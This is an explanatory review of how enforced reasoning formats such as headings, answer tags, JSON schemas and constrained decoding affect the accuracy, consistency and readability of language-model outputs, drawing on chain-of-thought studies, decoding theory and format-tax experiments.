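# Enforced reasoning sections and answer tags in language models: effects on readability, consistency and accuracy

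## What an enforced reasoning format is and what it might change

An enforced reasoning format is a layout that a language model must follow when it presents its reasoning and final answer. Usually the reasoning goes in its own section, and a heading, a pair of tags or a named field marks the answer. Developers impose these formats in tutoring programs, in software that extracts data from documents and in tests of the models themselves, mostly so that another program can find the answer. Many also expect the format to make the reasoning easier to read, keep the answer consistent with it and improve accuracy. Others suspect that it lowers accuracy or makes errors harder to notice.

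A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model does not change earlier tokens. A heading or an opening bracket therefore influences everything after it, and written reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes before the answer.

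A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples with written-out steps before each question. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not improve, and wrote fluent but illogical steps. That size threshold applied to models of that period. More recently, in *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured 84% accuracy on competition mathematics for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, when it answered in free form.

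Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the chain of thought improves accuracy, using two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. When the reasoning came after the answer, accuracy stayed at about the level of no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did no better, and replacing it with a bare equation helped little on GSM8K. Examples by three writers with different styles all gave LaMDA a large gain. If these results carry over to layouts, a layout may be harmless if it keeps the steps and their order, but harmful if it reduces the steps to equations or puts the answer first.

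### One problem in four layouts

Wei and colleagues open their paper with a problem about a cafeteria. It has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more; how many are left? In their illustration the model answers 27 without written steps and 9, the right number, with them. A free-form answer, one for which the developer requested no layout, might read:

```
  The cafeteria used 20 of its 23 apples, which left 3.
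  It then bought 6, so it now has 9 apples.
```

Under fixed headings:

```
  ## Reasoning
  23 - 20 = 3 apples left after lunch.
  3 + 6 = 9 apples after the purchase.

  ## Answer
  9
```

Between tags:

```
  <reasoning>
  23 - 20 = 3 apples left after lunch.
  3 + 6 = 9 apples after the purchase.
  </reasoning>
  <answer>9</answer>
```

And in JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields:

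```
  {
    "reasoning": "23 - 20 = 3 left after lunch. 3 + 6 = 9 after the purchase.",
    "answer": 9
  }
```

All four versions contain the same chain of thought, but the answer is easier to find in some than in others. A program has to guess which of the five numbers in the free-form version is the answer, whereas in the JSON version it can read the "answer" field.

Commercial guides contain layouts much like these. Google Cloud's *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning* has a sample prompt for JSON output with "think" and "answer" fields. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* divides its solution of 8x + 7 = -23 into steps, each with an explanation and the resulting equation, and puts the final answer in a separate field.

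### Ways of enforcing a format

The simplest way to get a particular layout is to ask for it in the prompt, but how well this works depends heavily on the model. In one test in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters broke the requested format in 65% of its outputs, and a Qwen model with 122 billion did so in 42%. Gemma 4, with 31 billion, followed the format every time. The most common error was a wrong field name, such as "result" instead of the requested "answers". *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), which covers nine models, includes failure categories for a conversational opening before the JSON and for Markdown markup around it. It also cites a finding by Liu and Meng that just rewording the prompt can make a model switch from the requested layout back to ordinary prose.

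A second way to get a model to follow a format is to put worked examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues' examples taught a light format of this kind by ending with a stock phrase that announced the answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, counts examples among the most reliable ways to steer layout. However, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can produce invalid output despite instructions, examples and reminders.

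Constrained decoding limits which tokens a model can choose. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and their types. Software turns the schema into a grammar and, at every step, blocks the tokens that would break it. If the schema for the apple problem requires a whole number as the answer, the model can write "9" in that place but not "nine". *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested this on five small models. The constraint raised the share of outputs that satisfied the schema from 78.6–92.9% to 100%. It fixed missing fields and numbers written as text, but not cases in which the model had misunderstood the instruction.

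Constrained decoding comes closest of these methods to guaranteeing the format, and the large providers sell it as a guarantee, with exceptions. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), OpenAI promised that every response would follow the schema unless the model refuses or stops early. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the same two exceptions and adds a minor one. Where the schema allows only certain fixed phrases, the model may capitalize them incorrectly. Anthropic's service also adds its own explanation of the format to the prompt. A developer who turns the feature on therefore gets both an instruction and a constraint, which makes their effects harder to tell apart.

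Training can teach a model to use the required layout. *FMBench* (2026) describes training on large amounts of text in that format. Another method is a format reward, a training signal the model receives for using the required tags, whatever they contain. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used one. Training makes the layout more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model can still produce other layouts.

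The last method moves the reasoning out of the visible output. In an interface with a thinking phase, the model generates its reasoning separately, before its response. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the Claude models' reasoning arrives in its own blocks ahead of the text. Developers cannot turn the feature off on several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. This separation does not ensure that there is any reasoning to read. The model may skip reasoning on an easy request, and when it does reason, developers get a summary by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty block.

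This has changed the standard advice. In 2025 Anthropic's *Chain of thought* advised developers to have Claude reason between thinking tags and answer between answer tags. Anthropic now treats that as a fallback for when the thinking phase is off, and warns that some models may decline to write out their reasoning. They may also decline when a JSON field asks for step-by-step reasoning, so Anthropic suggests requesting a short explanation instead. On these models, the reasoning section of an enforced format may contain a brief account written after the main reasoning has finished.

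### Six outcomes that are easy to confuse

Discussions of whether a format "works" often mix several outcomes, such as readability, consistency and accuracy. A format can improve one outcome while leaving another unchanged or making it worse, and each needs its own kind of check.

| Outcome | Question | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the output follow the required layout? | A parser or schema |
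| Accuracy | Is the final answer right? | A known correct answer |
| Reasoning–answer agreement | Is the final answer the one that the written reasoning supports? | A close reading of the reasoning |
| Run-to-run agreement | Do repeated runs on the same question give the same answer? | Several runs |
| Faithfulness | Does the written reasoning reflect what actually produced the answer? | Experiments on the model, such as editing its reasoning |
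| Readability | Can a person follow the reasoning and spot a mistake in it? | Human readers |

The apple problem shows how validity and accuracy come apart:

```
  {
    "reasoning": "23 - 2 = 21 left after lunch. 21 + 6 = 27 after the purchase.",
    "answer": 27
  }
```

This output has both fields, in the right order and of the right type, and the answer follows from the reasoning. But the model misreads 20 as 2 in its reasoning, so the answer is wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats this case, "wrong answer, valid schema", as more worrying than broken JSON. Broken JSON usually stops the program that tries to read it, while a valid output passes through even if the answer is wrong.

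Conversely, an output can contain the right answer and still fail because of its format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows an example from a task in which a model had to join the last letters of eight names. The letters are right and a person can read the JSON easily, but the paper counts the output as a failure because the model put it inside a Markdown code fence, the markup that sets off program code. The paper argues that the evaluation and the decoder should follow the same rule. If a fenced answer is acceptable, the schema should allow it. Otherwise, constrained decoding would block an output that the evaluators consider correct.

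Other studies score the answer separately from its format. Lee and colleagues first try to parse the output and, if that fails, search the text for the answer. On competition mathematics, their automatic search still missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, which made formats look more harmful than they were. They therefore had a language model judge those answers instead. Because scoring methods differ, two studies could report different accuracies for identical outputs.

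Next, an answer can be right and contradict the reasoning above it:

```
  {
    "reasoning": "23 - 20 = 3 left after lunch. 3 + 6 = 10 after the purchase.",
    "answer": 9
  }
```

A grader who looks only at the answer field gives full marks even if the steps say that 3 + 6 is 10, which would mislead a student who reads them. Flawed reasoning can also reach the right number by chance. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought by LaMDA 137B that had led to correct answers and found two where this had happened. That is a low rate, but it comes from one model and a small sample that included only correct answers.

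"Consistent" can mean that a model's answer agrees with its reasoning or that its answers agree across runs, and these have little to do with each other. A model that answers 27 on all twenty runs has perfect run-to-run agreement, whether or not its reasoning supports that answer. A model could also misread the question differently on each run and correctly derive a different answer from each misreading.

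Faithfulness is the hardest to establish, because it can't be judged from the output alone. In the correct JSON answer to the apple problem, every step is right and leads to 9. But the problem has been in print since 2022, so a current model may recall the number and write suitable steps in front of it, and the text would look the same. Wei and colleagues described a chain of thought as a window on the model's behaviour, but added that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

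### The case for fixed formats and the case against

The best-supported argument for an enforced format is that programs can parse the output. In a 2025 guide, Anthropic recommended tags partly because untagged reasoning was hard to strip from the answer. It also said that writing out reasoning reduces errors, makes responses better organised and makes debugging easier, but lengthens the output. These claimed benefits do not follow from easy parsing.

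A second argument is that people can scan a labelled layout faster. OpenAI gives the example of a mathematics tutor whose interface displays each part of a solution differently. However, a sample prompt in Anthropic's current guide asks for flowing prose in reports and technical explanations, on the grounds that lists fragment the information. Headings may help readers find a single step but make it harder to see how the steps connect.

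Supporters also hope that a required section prevents the model from skipping steps. Constrained decoding can force the output to include a "reasoning" field, but the model can still fill it with an empty string. Anthropic's service can require a list to have at least one item, but it cannot require at least three, and it cannot enforce a minimum length for text. The service also writes all required fields before any optional ones, so if a schema lists an optional "reasoning" field before a required "answer" field, the model still writes the answer first, and the reasoning comes too late to affect it.

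The main argument against an enforced format is that producing the layout takes effort away from solving the problem. *The Constraint Tax* describes output quality as a function of the resources available for reasoning, the resources used by formatting, and the number of tokens the model may generate. This function is a sketch, not a measured law, but it suggests looking for the effect in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. These models may need to write down partial sums, and they have to fit them among quotation marks, field names and brackets. The same schema might be a trivial burden for a large model. The usual measure of the damage is the format tax, which is free-form accuracy minus accuracy under the enforced format, in percentage points. A negative tax means that the format helped.

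The other objection is that readers may take tidiness as a sign of correctness. Numbered steps and a clearly marked result look like careful work, and the wrong apple answer above looks as careful as the right one. A format could therefore make readers check less and miss more errors, even while they report that the output is easier to read. To test this, researchers have to measure how many mistakes readers catch, since asking whether they like the layout would miss the effect.

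All of these are hypotheses, and some published examples can't be used to decide between them because they change two things at once. For instance, Anthropic's 2025 guide compares financial advice written without step-by-step reasoning to advice written with tagged reasoning, and finds the second richer. The improvement could come from the reasoning, the tags or both. An experiment that isolates the effect of the format has to compare tagged and untagged reasoning on the same questions with the same model. If the model has a thinking phase, it may also have worked out the answer before it writes the first heading, in which case the layout would have less effect.

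## Theory: how a format can change an answer

### Why the order of the fields matters

A language model writes from left to right, so it can use only the text that comes before the word it is writing. If a schema puts the "answer" field first, the model must produce its answer to the apple problem, 9, from the question alone. The reasoning it writes afterwards can explain or contradict that answer but cannot change it.

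Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that reasoning written after the answer did not help. They were testing whether worked steps help merely by activating relevant knowledge from the model's training, in which case the steps should help wherever they appear. They also tested whether extra tokens help simply by giving the model more computation, but having it write dots instead of steps did not help either. The models of that time apparently used the content of the steps they had written. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a reasoning template called STAR lost its effect when the prompt required the conclusion first.

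The argument from order has two limits. In an interface with a thinking phase, the model reasons before it writes any field, so the order of the visible fields should matter less. Diffusion language models also do not write strictly from left to right. They fill in a text over several passes, so an answer at the top may not have been written first. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests such models with prompts that require the answer to appear above the reasoning.

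Field names can also affect the answer, because they are part of the text the model processes. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) changed only the names, keeping the structure, field order and decoder fixed. Accuracy on GSM8K sometimes changed substantially, but the direction depended on the model and the task.

### Blocking tokens one at a time

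When constrained decoding blocks tokens, it sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

```
  q(token | text so far) = p(token | text so far) / Z    for a valid token
                         = 0                             for any other

  Z = total probability of the valid tokens at this step
```

Here p is the model's own probability. A token counts as valid if the text can still be completed into a valid output after it, however unlikely the model is to write that output.

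Ideally, the constraint would apply to whole outputs:

```
  Q(output) = p(output) / V    for a valid output
            = 0                for any other

  V = total probability of all valid outputs
```

One can sample from Q by letting the model write freely and discarding every invalid output. This wastes so much computation that researchers turned to constrained decoding instead, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025).

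The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose a model starts its output with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The ending is valid in 10% of outputs that start with A and 90% of those that start with B. Of 100 free outputs, 60 start with A, and 6 of those are valid. The other 40 start with B, and 36 of those are valid.

| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Free outputs, out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
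| Valid free outputs | 6 | 36 |
| Share under token-by-token blocking | 60% | 40% |
| Share among whole valid outputs | 14% | 86% |

Blocking doesn't change the probabilities of A and B, because both starts can lead to a valid ending. After A, however, it forces the model into an ending that it would rarely have chosen. Conditioning on the whole output being valid would give A a probability of only 6/42, or about 14%. Blocking therefore makes the right answer much less likely than it should be if that answer starts with B, although the same bias helps if it starts with A.

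Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the bias in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without a constraint. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to begin with 0 or 1, but after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000. The bias can also occur when the model has no preference between digits. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a model that picks 0 or 1 at random and must write three digits with exactly one 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each come up a third of the time, but blocking produces 100 half the time.

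Park and colleagues call sampling from Q "grammar-aligned decoding". To do it one token at a time, the software has to multiply each token's probability by its "expected future grammaticality", the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would end with a valid output. In the example, this chance is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, but ordinary blocking in effect treats both as 1. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a real model because it would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

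Their method, ASAp, therefore estimates it from earlier samples. The first sample uses ordinary blocking. The software records how much probability it blocked after each beginning, lowers its estimate for those beginnings, and samples again. With enough samples, the outputs provably approach the right distribution.

Removing this bias with ASAp did not reliably produce more correct answers. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B on small programming tasks. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and ordinary blocking produced 12, but on another, ASAp produced 69 and blocking produced 363. In the second case, ASAp converged slowly, and the bias of blocking happened to favour the most likely output. Removing the bias restores the model's original probabilities, which helps only if the model tends to assign higher probability to the right answer.

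Newer methods are meant to reduce the computation the correction requires. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) learns a correction from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model itself, and on two language tasks, a single output from the trained model scored higher than the results of methods that generate ten candidates.

The bias may often be small for reasoning formats. A text field accepts almost any sentence, and a model that has learned the layout can nearly always close the field and finish, so the chance of a valid ending is similar however the reasoning begins. Dead ends like 00000 are more likely with a strict grammar for formulas or program code.

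### When blocking cannot lower accuracy

*Constrained Decoding* contains a proof that seems to contradict all this. The proof holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed, assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer, and counts invalid outputs as wrong. Under blocking, the probability of the correct answer is its original probability divided by the Z of every step leading to it. No Z is larger than 1, so the probability cannot fall, and it rises if the software blocks anything the model might otherwise have written at any of those steps.

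The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Suppose A and B each have only one valid ending and the B output is correct. Without a constraint, the model writes that output 36% of the time. Blocking raises this to 40% because the model can no longer produce invalid outputs, while grammar-aligned decoding, the ideal, would raise it to 86%.

The proof does not cover every comparison that matters to a developer. If the schema requires a digit, the proof counts a free-form "nine" as wrong, though a human grader would accept it. The proof also assumes that the reasoning is fixed, so it does not apply when the reasoning itself is constrained. Such a constraint may remove good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones, and *Constrained Decoding* concludes that accuracy can rise or fall as a result. In its experiments, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally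 improved accuracy on two mathematics tests, but lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on one of them by 6.6%.

### A format with no room for steps

Experiments such as *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) suggested that strict formats can hinder reasoning, though they sometimes help with classification. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation that would hold for any model, however strong. They proved a limit on what transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can compute when the grammar permits only finitely many outputs and so leaves no room for open-ended reasoning.

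A transformer computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. A longer question adds work within each layer but does not add layers. The theorem describes this limit using a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if a circuit can solve it in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. In each round, many simple gates work in parallel, each checking whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC0, but problems that seem to need a long chain of steps, each depending on the last, are probably not.

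The proof builds on an earlier result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a TC0 circuit can reproduce one token step of a transformer, given a standard assumption about numerical precision. If a grammar permits only finitely many outputs, the longest has a fixed length of N tokens, so the model takes at most N steps. Stacking N circuits of fixed depth gives another circuit of fixed depth, and blocking the tokens that the grammar forbids adds only a trivial operation at each step. Every problem the model can solve in this format is therefore in TC0.

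Banerjee and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a network of one-way connections contains a path from point s to point t. The grammar permits only the outputs 0 and 1, so the model has to answer in a single step. Complexity theorists widely believe that this problem lies outside TC0, but this is unproven, so the theorem assumes it. If the assumption holds, no transformer can answer correctly for every network in this format, regardless of training. If the format allows written steps, a suitable transformer can solve the problem by simulating an ordinary computer program, one step per token.

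The theorem does not apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field before the answer. Such a field permits infinitely many outputs, so there is no longest output and no fixed N. For this kind of schema, Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any program whose number of steps grows no faster than a power of the input's length, there is a transformer that can write out the program's successive states in the reasoning field and then give the program's answer, all within the grammar. They leave open what happens under other grammars with infinitely many outputs.

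Neither result predicts the accuracy of a particular model. A trained model may use the same field badly, because the positive result concerns a transformer built for the purpose. The negative result concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a model might still handle every network it is given in practice.

The proof's limit also applies when a schema puts a short answer before open-ended reasoning. Such a schema permits infinitely many outputs, but the model still has only a fixed number of steps before the answer is complete, unless a thinking phase comes first. Some real interfaces come close to the theorem's conditions. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to answer hard mathematics problems through a forced function call, a message that contains only the inputs for another program. It wrote no visible reasoning, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 51% in a mode that required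 only valid JSON.

### Alternating free and constrained text

The CRANE method applies the grammar only where the output needs it. The prompt tells the model to put formulas between the markers << and >>. Generation then proceeds as follows:

1. The model begins without any constraint and writes its reasoning as ordinary text.
2. When it writes <<, the software turns the grammar on, and the model can continue only with a valid formula.
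3. When it writes >>, the software turns the grammar off again.
4. The cycle repeats for each intermediate formula and for the final one.

In one test problem, the model had to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle, with some hours free and a different rate after the first paid hour. With the grammar alone, the model wrote a valid but incorrect formula. With free reasoning and no grammar, its formula had the right structure but used a time function that the task did not allow. With CRANE, the formula was valid and correct.

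On a set of such problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38% with CRANE, 29% with the grammar alone and 29% with free reasoning. The outputs under the grammar alone averaged 27 tokens and contained no reasoning, so some of CRANE's advantage over them is the usual benefit of a chain of thought. Some of its advantage over free reasoning comes from repairing invalid formulas, which made up 18% of the free outputs.

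A second test, on translating statements into formal logic, supports the positive theorem. Its grammar allowed reasoning in comments, and all three models did better with the grammar than with free reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32% without the grammar, 39% with it and 46% with CRANE.

CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also needs an output format that allows free text at the start. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* points out that when the first token has to follow the schema, as in a function call, switching methods like CRANE are no different from ordinary constrained decoding.

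### Explanations that remain hypotheses

The theorems do not explain why accuracy might fall when a format has a reasoning field in the right place. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true.

One possible explanation is that models reason more briefly inside a format. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free-form and formatted outputs. The formatted output was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free form became wrong most often where the length changed most, with rates above 40% at the extremes. But these errors were common when outputs grew much longer as well as when they shrank, so brevity can't explain all of them. The data are also correlational, and difficult questions might cause both the change in length and the error.

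A model may also run out of tokens. Developers usually cap output length, and field names, brackets and repeated text count toward the cap. If the output reaches the cap before the answer, the question counts as wrong even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. This differs from brief reasoning, where the model stops by itself well below the cap. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) traced a Qwen model's implausibly low score of 27% to a thinking phase that had been cut short.

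Another explanation is that formatting the answer uses resources the model needs to solve the problem, especially in small models. A thinking phase would help by letting the model solve the problem before formatting the answer. Lee and colleagues found that thinking phases were similar in length with and without a format request, and that at most about 3% of their sentences mentioned formatting.

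*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* instead attributes the distortion to forced tokens that the model would not have chosen. If a model would normally begin with "The answer is" but the software forces an opening brace, the model has to generate the rest of its answer from an unlikely beginning. The paper measures the distortion by adding up log(1/Z) over all steps, where Z is the total probability the model gives to the tokens the format allows. It calls this sum the "projection tax". If a brace is the only token allowed, it adds about 4.6 when its probability is 1% and almost nothing when its probability is 99%.

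Its example is the equation 3(2x - 1) = 81, with a schema that contains only an answer field. Constrained decoding gave 27, while writing a free draft first gave the correct answer, 14. But 27 is the result of the first step, dividing 81 by 3. The model may have failed because the schema left no room for the rest of the calculation, and the unlikely brace may have contributed little to the error.

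The four explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where losses should be largest | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened reasoning | Outputs much shorter than the free-form ones but below the cap | Getting the model to write out all steps inside the format |
| Exhausted token budget | Outputs that reach the cap, especially in wordy formats | A higher cap |
| Competition with the layout | Complex layouts and weaker models, even at equal length | A simpler layout or a stronger model |
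| Unlikely forced tokens | Constrained decoding, compared with the same prompt unconstrained | Instructions or a draft that make the layout more likely |

Delayed formatting, in which the model reasons freely and fills in the format afterwards, should help whichever of the four explanations is right, so its success cannot show which one is. More informative tests include switching the constraint on and off under the same prompt, raising the cap, and comparing outputs of equal length.

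## Controlled experiments: does the cost come from the request or the decoder?

An enforced format can affect accuracy through the request, which changes the prompt, and through constrained decoding, which limits the tokens the model can choose. An experiment can separate these effects by asking the same questions with no required format, with a request for the format, and with the same request plus constrained decoding. The debate began in 2024 with experiments that often changed the prompt and the decoder together.

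### The dispute of 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Three of their tasks required reasoning: GSM8K, joining the last letters of several names, and working out where objects end up after a series of swaps. The formatted outputs had only two fields, reasoning and answer. On GSM8K, asking for JSON with these fields lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 77% to 49% and Llama's from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's stayed at 89%.

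Claude 3 Haiku had the largest loss, from 87% to 23%, but 60% of its JSON outputs had parsing errors. Parsing errors can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss, because almost all of its outputs parsed. When Tam and colleagues asked that model for JSON without naming any fields, it scored 75%, close to its free-form result.

Some of the worst scores came from JSON mode, a setting in commercial interfaces that makes the model return valid JSON without imposing a particular schema. GPT-3.5 Turbo joined the letters correctly 57% of the time in free form and 2% of the time in JSON mode. All of its JSON-mode outputs put the answer before the reasoning, so the comparison also measured the loss of the chain of thought. JSON mode helped in a task that mainly required choosing from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases rose from 42% to 85%.

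Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. Kurt objected that the formatted and free-form prompts differed too much. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama required the model to use "the tool" but named no tool, did not mention JSON and listed no fields. Kurt also criticised the use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers for scoring. On a single set of recorded Llama outputs, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

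Kurt then re-ran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with new prompts:

| Task | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

These gains are small. The letters task has 150 questions, so a difference of four percentage points is only six answers. Kurt's schema for that task also required exactly four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers as well as wrong layouts. In *JSONSchemaBench*, a benchmark for constrained decoding software, Geng and colleagues (2025) also reported small gains.

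Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's unconstrained prompts for GSM8K and the letters task also asked for JSON. On those tasks, Kurt's re-run therefore measured the effect of constrained decoding on a model already asked for JSON, but not the effect of the request itself. Castillo let the unconstrained model answer in plain text. Llama still did about as well with constrained JSON as with plain text, and so did GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K and the letters task. On shuffled objects, however, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in plain text and 90% in constrained JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in plain text and 66% in constrained JSON.

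Castillo found that a reasonable prompt did not always remove the loss, but this result could not show whether the request or the decoder had caused it. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, lists weakly controlled comparisons among the possible limitations of earlier studies.

### Testing the request and the decoder separately

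Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to separate the effect of the request from that of the decoder. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Olmo 3 7B, SmolLM3-3B and Nemotron 3 Nano. They also tested GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast through their developers' interfaces. All ten are older than the leading models of December 2026.

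Three tasks tested reasoning, using 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions with four choices each, and 500 logic puzzles in which clues determine who has which attribute. A fourth task had 500 writing assignments. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each formatted prompt contained the grammar, two worked examples or both, and the researchers ran it with and without the constraint.

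The experiments on open-weight models covered 144 combinations of model, reasoning task, format and decoder setting. For each combination, a statistical test compared the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 combinations, rose significantly in 4 and showed no clear difference in 68. Of the 72 losses, 40 were in mathematics, 26 in the puzzles and only 6 in science, which had fewer questions, so a difference was also harder to detect.

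Most of the accuracy loss came from the request. When the prompt included both the grammar and the examples, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect in this comparison, 36 showed it without the constraint. Adding examples or the grammar to the prompt did not remove the loss.

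The decoder's effect is small on average but larger in mathematics. There, five of the six open-weight models lost about 5 points with the request alone and 9 with the constraint, averaged over all prompts and formats. The exception, Nemotron 3 Nano, lost 25 points in LaTeX without the constraint and only 4 with it.

The results for the other four models were mixed. The table gives the change from free-form accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the reasoning tasks.

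| Model | Request alone | Request and constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | -5.2 | -8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | -15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The three newer models lost almost nothing from the request, so a large loss is not inevitable. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether this is due to the models' size, special training for structured output or some other part of their training.

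The decoder can still cause severe losses, as it did with GPT-5.4-nano. The model did well with constrained JSON, but the XML constraint lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 59 points, while the request alone lowered it by about 3. Instead of calculating, the model filled the answer with placeholders, such as a remark that it would now solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its structured-output training focused on JSON.

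### What the grammars allow

The grammars required only a reasoning part followed by an answer part. In JSON these were two fields, in Markdown two headings, and in XML two pairs of tags inside an outer pair. So the losses cannot come from a long list of required fields or from an answer that precedes the reasoning.

However, the XML grammar had a restriction that matters in mathematics. Neither the reasoning nor the answer could contain the characters < and >, which XML uses for tags. A model could write the first of these lines but not the second:

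```
  x is less than 3, so x = 1 or x = 2.
  x < 3, so x = 1 or x = 2.
```

The grammar could also cause a worse problem than awkward wording by ending the reasoning in the middle of a step. If the model writes "<" to begin an inequality, the grammar accepts the character because the closing tag also begins with it, and the decoder would then have to complete the tag.

Lee and colleagues do not discuss this restriction, so its effect on their results is an inference. In mathematics, the XML constraint lowered the scores of five of the six open-weight models by 4 to 8 points beyond the drop from the request alone, which fits the explanation. But the JSON constraint, which permits both characters, lowered some models' scores by as much or more, and GPT-5-nano lost less than 2 points under the XML constraint. The restriction may explain part of the drop caused by the decoder in XML, but it does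 not explain the drop across formats in general.

### Which answers change

Lee and colleagues also examined "flips", questions that a model answered correctly in free form but incorrectly in a format. About 24% of the correct free-form answers flipped without the constraint and 26% with it. Flips were most common where the output became much shorter or much longer.

The curve looked nearly the same with and without constrained decoding and appeared in all six open-weight models. This suggests that the request had already changed how the models reasoned. Much shorter outputs may leave out steps, and much longer ones may come from reasoning that has gone wrong.

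Many flips are probably due to chance. Lee and colleagues randomly sampled one output per question, so a second free-form attempt would also have changed some answers. The models answered about 62% of questions correctly in free form. Losing 24% of those correct answers would lower accuracy by about 15 points, but the request lowered it by only about 4, so many other answers must have gone from wrong to right.

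### Reasoning first and formatting later

Lee and colleagues tested two versions of delayed formatting as a remedy. In the first, the prompt doesn't mention a format, the model answers in free form, and a second call puts that answer into the required format. In the second, the prompt requests the format from the start, but the model thinks before writing its visible output.

The table compares each remedy with a single formatted output without thinking. It covers 72 combinations of open-weight model, reasoning task and format.

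| Remedy | Significantly better | No clear difference | Significantly worse | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second call | 42 | 28 | 2 | 6.8 points |
| Thinking phase | 43 | 18 | 11 | 9.2 points |

The thinking phase improved results in 22 of the 24 mathematics comparisons and worsened none. On the puzzles, it improved 13 and worsened 8. But thinking also raises free-form accuracy. Qwen3-32B's free-form accuracy in mathematics rose from 84% to 94%, so part of the average gain is unrelated to formatting. Against the fairer baseline of free-form answering with thinking, the models' average results on each task ranged from 3 points worse to 8 points better.

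The second call is the safer remedy, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. With it, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points above their free-form accuracy on the science questions, perhaps because the second call supplied an answer where the draft had no clear one. The second call can also lose a correct answer. When the prompt contained the grammar but no examples, Qwen3-8B still scored 36 points below free form on puzzles in LaTeX. When the two remedies were combined with the same kind of prompt, Olmo 3.1 32B lost 16 to 22 points in mathematics in every format except JSON.

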